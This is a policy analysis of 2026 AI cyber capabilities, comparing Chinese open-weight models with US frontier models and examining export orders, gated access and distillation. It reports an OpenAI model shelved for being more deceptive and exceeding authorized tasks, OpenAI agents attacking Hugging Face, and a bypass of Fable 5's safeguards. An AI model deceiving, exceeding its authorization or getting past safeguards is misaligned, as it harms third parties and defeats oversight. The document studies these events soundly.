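The lag and the ratio matter to different defenders. A hospital with outdated software is vulnerable to any model above a certain level of capability, and that level doesn't rise when American labs release something better. A shorter lag is bad for the hospital because attackers will reach that level sooner. A large bank that uses the newest closed model to look for flaws before attackers do depends more on its relative advantage over an attacker with an open model, which has been roughly constant. Restrictions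 thus withheld about as large a relative advantage in 2026 as in 2025, but they kept any particular capability out of reach for less time.

### How the spring forecasts turned out

Three people or organizations gave figures in the spring that can now be checked against events. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated in April that Chinese models were roughly six months behind in general ability, according to Fortune (2026). Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that lag would put a comparable Chinese model in early October. Bengio did not present his estimate as a forecast, and he thought the gap did little to reduce the underlying risk.

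IAPS made the most specific prediction: adversaries could have a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and one as capable as Claude Mythos Preview by November "or sooner". It calculated these dates by adding seven months, an estimate of how far Chinese models lagged in general ability, to each Claude model's release date.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a wider range on 5 May at a livestreamed event for the financial industry. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reported that he put Chinese models six to twelve months behind Anthropic's and said companies had roughly that long to fix their software. That range runs from 5 November 2026 to 5 May 2027, counted from the day of the speech.

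The date IAPS forecast for Chinese models to match Opus 4.6 was too late. GLM-5.2 had already matched it on AISI's short tasks in June, and Kimi K3 got about as far as Opus 4.6 through a weakly defended network in July.

The forecasts for Mythos Preview were most accurate on breaking into networks. In AISI's December test, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 24 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, and its weights were released just under seven months after the announcement. IAPS's forecast was therefore almost exactly right. Amodei's range began one day after the weights were released, so only its lower end was close. A bank that planned around the middle of the range would have expected to have until February.

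The outcome for exploits is less clear. In September, Amodei's company wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" (Fasano and colleagues) and named GLM-5.3. That model's weights had been public since about the end of August, less than four months after Amodei spoke. If building complete exploits without human help counts as a match, Amodei's range was too optimistic by at least two months, and IAPS's forecast was right only because it included "or sooner".

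However, Amodei spoke of equal capabilities, and GLM-5.3 does not meet that stricter standard. It is five points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI, which mostly measures exploit building, and well behind Mythos 5 on Z.ai's own exploit results. AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not cover exploit writing. No published test has shown equal capabilities, but Amodei's range does not end for another five months.

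No one can properly score the forecasts about finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI wrote in June that every available test of finding them in source code was already close to saturated. The tests would therefore show little difference whether Chinese models have matched Mythos Preview at this task or are still far behind.

The forecasts were more accurate than those another reasonable method would have produced. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. A forecaster who expected open models to continue at their old pace would have added those seven months to the usual lag and predicted a match with Mythos Preview after about a year, in the spring of 2027. On network intrusion, open models also jumped ahead of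 their old pace and matched Mythos Preview in half that time.

The three forecasts were correct for only one jump, and they were not independent, since all of them relied on similar estimates of a general lag. The assumption of a constant lag held once, in a year when both American and Chinese labs were improving quickly. This is weak evidence that the lag will stay constant after the next jump.

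### The expectation for 2027

Faisal reported that AISI expects open-weight equivalents to today's closed models during 2027. That forecast is cautious. If the lag stayed between four and seven months, the equivalents would arrive with most of the year left, and they could still arrive in 2027 if the lag grew to a full year.

It would fail if Chinese labs could no longer keep up, for example because they lacked computing power or had less access to American models to learn from. It could also fail because of what the labs choose to publish. The open-weight lag would lengthen, even if Chinese research had not slowed, if a developer reduced a model's hacking ability more successfully than Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or if the leading Chinese developers kept their best weights private, as Alibaba sometimes does.

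The forecast could also be too slow if a lab publishes a model that leads on some cyber task from the day of its release, or if someone steals the weights of a closed model. The trend doesn't account for either event because it covers only how long Chinese labs have taken to build and release their own models.

GPT-6 Astra, which can break into Zero Energy, the well-secured range, was available by 23 October 2026. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applies to this task too, an open-weight model should be able to break in by late May 2027. If none can by then, the lag for this task is longer than seven months.

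## What US restrictions did in 2026

In June 2026, the US government used a legal order to restrict two AI models. The order lasted 18 days and ended almost four months before a Chinese lab released a comparable model, so it ended for reasons other than Chinese parity. Anthropic's voluntary limits on its strongest cyber models lasted far longer, but they protected less as Chinese labs caught up on some tasks while the limits were still in force.

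### Gated access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Anthropic needed no legal authority to restrict Mythos Preview. It did not make the model generally available and chose who could use it, at first about 50 organizations. Under Project Glasswing, the launch partners use the model for defensive security work, and the other organizations scan their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

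On 2 June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the new members included Samsung and NATO. In *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries*, Liyanage (2026) wrote that the expansion focused on power, water, healthcare and communications, and that an attack on the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

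By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The main criticism of the program is that only about 200 organizations had the model. How much this matters to other defenders depends on who writes their software. A rural hospital that runs Microsoft products can benefit from Microsoft's access if it installs the patches, but a small firm that writes its own code benefits very little.

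Anthropic continued to restrict access to the versions with fewer safeguards as it upgraded them, even after it put Fable 5 on general sale in June and opened applications to security professionals in October. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as still limited to a small set of vetted organizations.

OpenAI restricted access to a narrower product. Liyanage reported that by early June it had launched a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for testing. But anyone could already use the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. OpenAI was presumably relying on safeguards to keep attackers from using its cyber abilities, while Anthropic relied on a list of approved users until it released Fable 5. Either company could change its policy without anyone else's approval.

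### Voluntary testing before release

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The Washington Times (2026) listed Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, among the draft's reported opponents.

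The draft would have let developers give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30. Companies had reportedly worried that a longer window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, found the two versions otherwise almost identical. BGR noted that the final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The draft was voluntary too, so Trump shortened an optional review and did not remove a testing requirement.

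The order is partly a plan for distributing covered frontier models to defenders. Officials can test a model and, if the developer agrees, help choose the trusted partners who receive it next. The order, as published in the Federal Register, also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

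Given the release lag of four to seven months, the shorter window leaves trusted partners more time before a comparable open-weight model appears. If a lab had used all 90 days, they would have had one to four months. With 30 days, they have three to six. This assumes that Chinese labs' progress doesn't depend on American releases. If they need released American models to catch up, they cannot start until the release, and testing takes less time away from defenders.

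White House officials previewed the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release for review. During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and keep detailed logs. The framework explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted.

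That exclusion may not last, because officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The change could bring in American developers who publish their weights, but the program is voluntary, so it would cover Moonshot or Z.ai only if they chose to take part.

The framework's secrecy has also drawn criticism. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but officials later declined to hand over the key ones, according to The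 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret is that a lab that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them or to stay just under the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, and a small security company cannot apply for early access if it doesn't know who qualifies.

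### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report. On Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

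The order also applied to people inside the United States who were not citizens or lawful residents. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not the user's nationality or immigration status, so Anthropic shut off both models for everyone but left its other models running.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models or obtain them by diversion, according to a copy of the letter cited in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It also argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of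 millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had given anyone a new ability. Several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Withdrawing Fable 5 could not keep these particular abilities from attackers, because other models, at least one of them Chinese, already had them.

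Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not fully independent.

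The government's position is easier to defend as a precaution. Within days of the launch, officials had learned that someone had got past the safeguards Anthropic had described as its strongest. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a universal bypass eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A short pause to check whether Amazon's method could lead to something worse could have been sensible. But officials could have asked for a pause on Fable 5 alone, and nothing published about the bypass explains why they also restricted Mythos 5.

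The order barring Mythos 5 took the model away from Anthropic's vetted partners, but ordinary attackers had never had access to it. The order could have hindered a spy working for one of those partners, which may be what Lutnick had in mind, but no published evidence shows that anyone had misused the model this way. The loss to defenders was probably modest because Anthropic left its other models running, presumably including Mythos Preview for the partners who already had it.

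### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send privately to tell a single company that it needs an export license. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

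The regulation fits the order poorly because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Commerce applied the license requirement to every foreign person. Mayer Brown thought BIS had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for a requirement that ignored both the user's country and the intended use.

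The larger dispute is over whether using a model through the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as an export to that person's home country. The rule applies only to a "release" of the technology. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, while a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights.

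BIS had earlier concluded, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely on someone else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS did not already have it.

Commerce could reply that a customer may be able to extract some of a model's technology by distilling its answers. But the Harvard Law Review essay draws a parallel with finished, machine-readable programs. The same regulations exclude these programs from the rule on foreign nationals in the United States, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. If that possibility doesn't make a program's release an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't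 make access to a model's answers an export either. The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for the few employees who handled weights, and much weaker for the customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure in an 18 June letter, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they understood the 2018 act to require (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, July 2026).

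Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving the main legal questions unsettled. Even if the order's legal basis was weak, that gave Anthropic little short-term protection, because it had to comply the same evening and a lawsuit usually takes much longer than 18 days. Another letter from the administration could affect another lab just as quickly.

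### The return of both models

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June with a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained offline. More than 100 companies and institutions, many in the Fortune 500, regained access to Mythos 5, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

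The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again before the heavily guarded one. This makes sense because officials could review a list of about 100 organizations, but not everyone who might use a public product. Lutnick also stopped using nationality to decide who could be trusted with Mythos 5 when he exempted the partners' foreign employees.

On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a license was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

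In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption to users continued after the order ended. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the order improved safety only slightly.

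Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide computing power for joint research. These were one company's commitments, and Commerce's withdrawal set no general rule for future cases.

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how serious a bypass is. The four criteria are how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon bypass would score low on added capability because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could already do the same thing. As open-weight models improve, more bypasses will score low on this criterion, even if the bypassed model is just as dangerous as before.

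### OpenAI's two delays

On the day Lutnick eased the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It showed the government what the model could do and released it first to a small group of partners, whose participation it disclosed to officials. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely in the following weeks.

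Commerce issued no order to OpenAI, so the GPT-5.6 delay was formally voluntary. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its newest models overnight. Sean Cooksey of BGR had written earlier in June that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. The delay gives that fear some support, although OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with officials while they were designing the framework.

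OpenAI held back another model for a different reason. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

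Chinese parity weakens the case for gated access much more than the case for this kind of delay. A model that exceeds its instructions can do damage by itself, whoever else has a similar one, so delaying it still has a safety benefit after a Chinese lab such as Moonshot releases its own. OpenAI had good reason to take this risk seriously after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Competition could still make such a delay harder to maintain, because customers may not wait.

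### Durations compared with the release lag

The table compares each restriction with the time Chinese labs took to produce something comparable, using the test results in earlier sections. For government testing, it uses AISI's general range.

| Restriction | Decision by | How long it lasted | Time until a comparable Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access to Mythos Preview and its less guarded successors | Anthropic | More than six months, with wider access from June and October | About 6.5 months for network intrusion; no demonstrated match on exploit writing |
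| Gated access to GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | In testing by early June; end date unclear | About 4 months for a near match with ordinary GPT-5.5 |
| Government testing under the executive order | Developer, voluntarily | Up to 30 days per model | Usually 4 to 7 months |
| Order on Fable 5 | Commerce | 18 days | None for the behavior in the Amazon report, which Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce |
| Order on Mythos 5 | Commerce | 14 days for over 100 US organizations; longer for others | About 4.5 months for network intrusion |
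| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Weeks, by OpenAI's estimate | No match on exploit writing by August |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Until a successor came out in November | Not measurable, since OpenAI did not release the model |

The Commerce order on Mythos 5 was in effect for only about 13% of the 137 days between that model's release and the announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither part of the order gave defenders a measurable amount of extra time, because attackers had no general access to Mythos 5 and could get the behavior described in the Amazon report from other models.

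Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview achieved more. No downloadable model matched Mythos Preview at breaking into defended networks until October, so the limits probably kept a useful capability from attackers for about half a year. How much the limits contributed is uncertain, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available throughout and would have given much of the same ability to an attacker who could get past its safeguards.

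### Effects on allies, customers and labs

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the withdrawal of Fable 5 cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning or any contractual remedy. Allied organizations in Project Glasswing still lacked access to Mythos 5 after Commerce lifted the license requirement on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organizations and was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

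Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this exposes every country without a leading AI developer. If defending hospitals, power grids and banks comes to depend on American models, Washington can remove part of an ally's defense within days. Almost none of these countries could build an equivalent at home. The cost of training the best models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them.

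Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial protections. Allies could negotiate guaranteed access, pool computing power within a region, and run models on hardware they control. They could also keep open-weight models in reserve, though these would often be Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski find this last option more capable than people commonly assume, but also more open to political objections. For example, a government might object to a power company using a Chinese model.

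The harm to allied defense is mostly a prediction so far, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A hospital that hadn't changed its default passwords, for example, did not become much less safe when Fable 5 went offline for 18 days. The documented harm is the interruption itself and the evidence that it could happen again. Guaranteed access would address the risk of another interruption, but an ally would have to trust Washington to keep the guarantee in the kind of emergency when it is most likely to break it.

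Critics also expected the restrictions to push customers toward Chinese models. This was plausible because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after Fable 5 went offline. But customers who wanted a capable model could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they did not need a Chinese one. Their stronger reason to switch was reliability, because nobody can withdraw weights a company has already downloaded.

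The clearest documented switch to a Chinese model came in July, when Hugging Face's defenders turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards on commercial services blocked their requests. Restricting tasks can therefore send a defender to a Chinese model in an emergency, but this case does not show that the June order caused a wider move. The number of customers who changed suppliers because of the order is unknown.

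A third prediction is that labs will keep their best models to themselves if releasing them invites government action. The executive order allows this because its testing window counts back from the date a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, so a model with no planned release has no testing window. Officials also prefer to test nearly finished models, so they may see little of what a lab uses internally.

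Labs keep strong models private for a time. Anthropic could use Mythos Preview internally about six weeks before announcing it, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But labs had reasons to hold models back before any government restriction, including the need to test them. Nothing published shows that the June order made them wait longer, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the day after it could. Labs also need revenue from new models, which limits how long they can wait.

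A model kept inside a lab can still pose risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators have focused on the terms of public release and given too little attention to how models are deployed and contained. If release restrictions led labs to rely more on private models, officials would find it harder to anticipate the next such failure, and defenders outside the labs would have less time to prepare for what those models can do.

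## How Chinese labs catch up, and what slows them

Chinese labs use their own research, answers copied from American models, and American chips. Nobody outside the labs can say how much each contributes, so it is hard to predict how much cutting off any one of them would lengthen the lag. The labs and the Chinese government could also lengthen the lag themselves by publishing fewer models, and in 2026 some of them took small steps toward doing so.

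### The labs' own training

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer refines it with worked examples and with practice tasks that reward success. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro just over three months after Kimi K3, and wrote on its Kimi blog that the newer model is K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Z.ai also went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without pre-training a new base model.

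Stanford researchers found that Chinese labs also prioritize models that need less computing power, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. Many of these models use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. The Decoder presented this focus on efficiency as a response to American limits on chip sales.

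The companies' own accounts are incomplete evidence, because a lab that trained on a rival model's answers has little reason to mention it. "Post-training" can include both practice tasks that Moonshot built and examples that Claude generated, so Moonshot's description of its methods and the American accusations against it could both be true.

### Distillation from American models

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways labs can use a strong model when distilling it into a weaker one. The strong model can write new training material, remove errors and duplicates from existing material, and supply step-by-step reasoning that teaches the weaker model how to reach an answer. It can also grade the weaker model's attempts, so that training reinforces the ones that score well. Grading is most valuable where no simple check exists, such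 as when judging whether a large program still works properly after a model has rewritten it in another programming language.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, and to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

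Anthropic could see the requests, but usually not what the labs did with the answers. Its best evidence concerns MiniMax, because it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic traced the other campaigns through technical records that it has not published in full, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits, according to Just Security.

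CNAS argues the volume was large enough to matter. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, and notes that even a third of that far exceeds the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1. But the three labs did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so if its exchanges were of average length, it got only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens. The comparison is much more persuasive for MiniMax.

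On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made the stronger claim that distillation is the "critical core" of development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The US agencies inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are better evidence of how hard the labs tried than of how much they gained.

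Some of the agencies' details are also inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was released until the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give would still end before either American model was released. This is a reason for caution about the detailed lists, though it does not refute the general accusation, which several American companies support.

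The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The June order temporarily took Fable 5 offline, so it was on sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out. That was long enough to influence the last stage of post-training, but Fable 5 is unlikely to be the source of most of Kimi K3's ability. The order therefore briefly cut off a supply of training data, and gated access to Mythos Preview did so for longer. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, restricting American models may lengthen their lag.

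Measuring directly how much a Chinese model depends on copied data would require training it twice, with and without that data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep copying if it didn't help them. That is reasonable, but copying can be worthwhile even if it saves only a few weeks, so the argument doesn't show how much the models depend on it.

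### The Chinese replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and none of the six companies named in the September advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In April, the embassy called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

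Alibaba also did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said distillation is common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that the technique is common, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, but that does not answer the accusation about fake accounts. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American labs themselves face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission.

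Anthropic has a commercial and a political interest in this dispute. It competes with the companies it accused, and CyberScoop noted that it paired the February disclosure with a call for stronger export controls. Other evidence comes from Reuters, which examined more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications and found that military-linked institutions had trained systems on American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). That supports the claim that the practice is widespread in China, but it doesn't show how much Moonshot or Z.ai relies on it.

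### The House report

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November, they concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The public version relies on the September advisory for this claim, so it does not independently confirm it. A classified annex may contain more evidence.

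The committees did draw attention to a legal source of training data. American data-labeling firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling data to Chinese labs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which attributes the figure to Forbes and notes that the committees did not confirm it themselves. CNAS had argued that Chinese labs probably depend on distillation because China's own industry for expert training data is underdeveloped. If the labs can buy that data from American companies, CNAS's inference is weaker, and blocking fake accounts would achieve less.

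The committees' chairmen also wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which came out a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and still scored lower than Mythos Preview on exploits. The chairmen are right that six months is no longer a safe assumption, but their example shows a lag of several months.

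### False accounts and resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs reach it through intermediaries. The simplest is a "transfer station", the NSA, CISA and FBI's term for a gray-market service that resells access to American models. Anthropic found that such services run thousands of accounts at once and replace any that it bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts and hid the labs' requests by mixing them with ordinary customers' requests. Labs also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, according to the three agencies.

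American companies have trouble seeing the full extent of a copying campaign because a lab can split its requests among a developer's own service, a cloud provider such as Amazon, and routing services that send requests to the cheapest supplier. CNAS points out that Amazon promises cloud customers not to share their inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore learn little about requests that reach Claude through Amazon. Amazon has less reason to look for copying because it doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead.

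The agencies recommend that companies share information with each other and secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less useful. The Next Web objected that a company would sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would get worse answers without knowing why. For a defender who relies on a model to check code, a subtly wrong answer could be worse than a refusal.

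Attackers can also buy access to American models through transfer stations instead of relying on a Chinese substitute. The safeguards still apply, so these buyers would get Fable 5 with its classifiers. A list of approved organizations, like the one for Mythos 5, is harder to get around with a fake account than a ban on a whole country, because an impostor would have to pass as a specific organization on the list.

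### Whether distillation copies exploit skill

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but wrote no complete exploits on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the model would have picked up general knowledge, programming and the ability to carry out long tasks. It would have learned little about writing exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests. The testers had switched off those safeguards on the American models, so they measured an ability that distillers would have had little chance to copy.

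Some of the evidence fits. The three agencies accuse Moonshot of copying skills that include software engineering and math but not security work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said in April that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he was speaking about copying in general, three months before Kimi K3 came out.

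A simpler explanation for Kimi K3's score of zero may be its general level of ability. It got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a weakly defended network, and Opus 4.6 hardly ever produced a working Firefox exploit. If Kimi K3 was generally at that level, it would have written few exploits for a browser engine whether or not Moonshot had copied anything. The comparison is rough because Firefox and Chrome have different protections.

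GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with the suggestion. The three agencies accuse Z.ai of copying billions of tokens from American models by the middle of 2026, yet GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in August. Z.ai had trained it on security tasks that a computer can grade, which doesn't require an American model to teach it or grade its work. A lab that copies only general skill can apparently develop much of the security skill itself.

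To test this properly, researchers could take two copies of the same open-weight model, train one on Claude's ordinary answers, and compare how well both write exploits. This would be affordable with a small model, though the result might not hold for large ones. Until someone runs this test, the lack of exploit writing in distillation data is best treated as a possible contributor to Kimi K3's result. If the effect is real, Anthropic's classifiers slow the spread of exploit-writing skill as well as stopping direct misuse, but judging by GLM-5.3, the delay is a matter of months.

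### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would remove the lag altogether, because the thief would have the model itself and could train away its refusals. There is little public evidence of such theft. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case shows that an insider may take valuable material, but those trade secrets did not necessarily include a leading model's weights. The accusations against Moonshot, Z.ai and the other labs concern copied answers rather than stolen weights.

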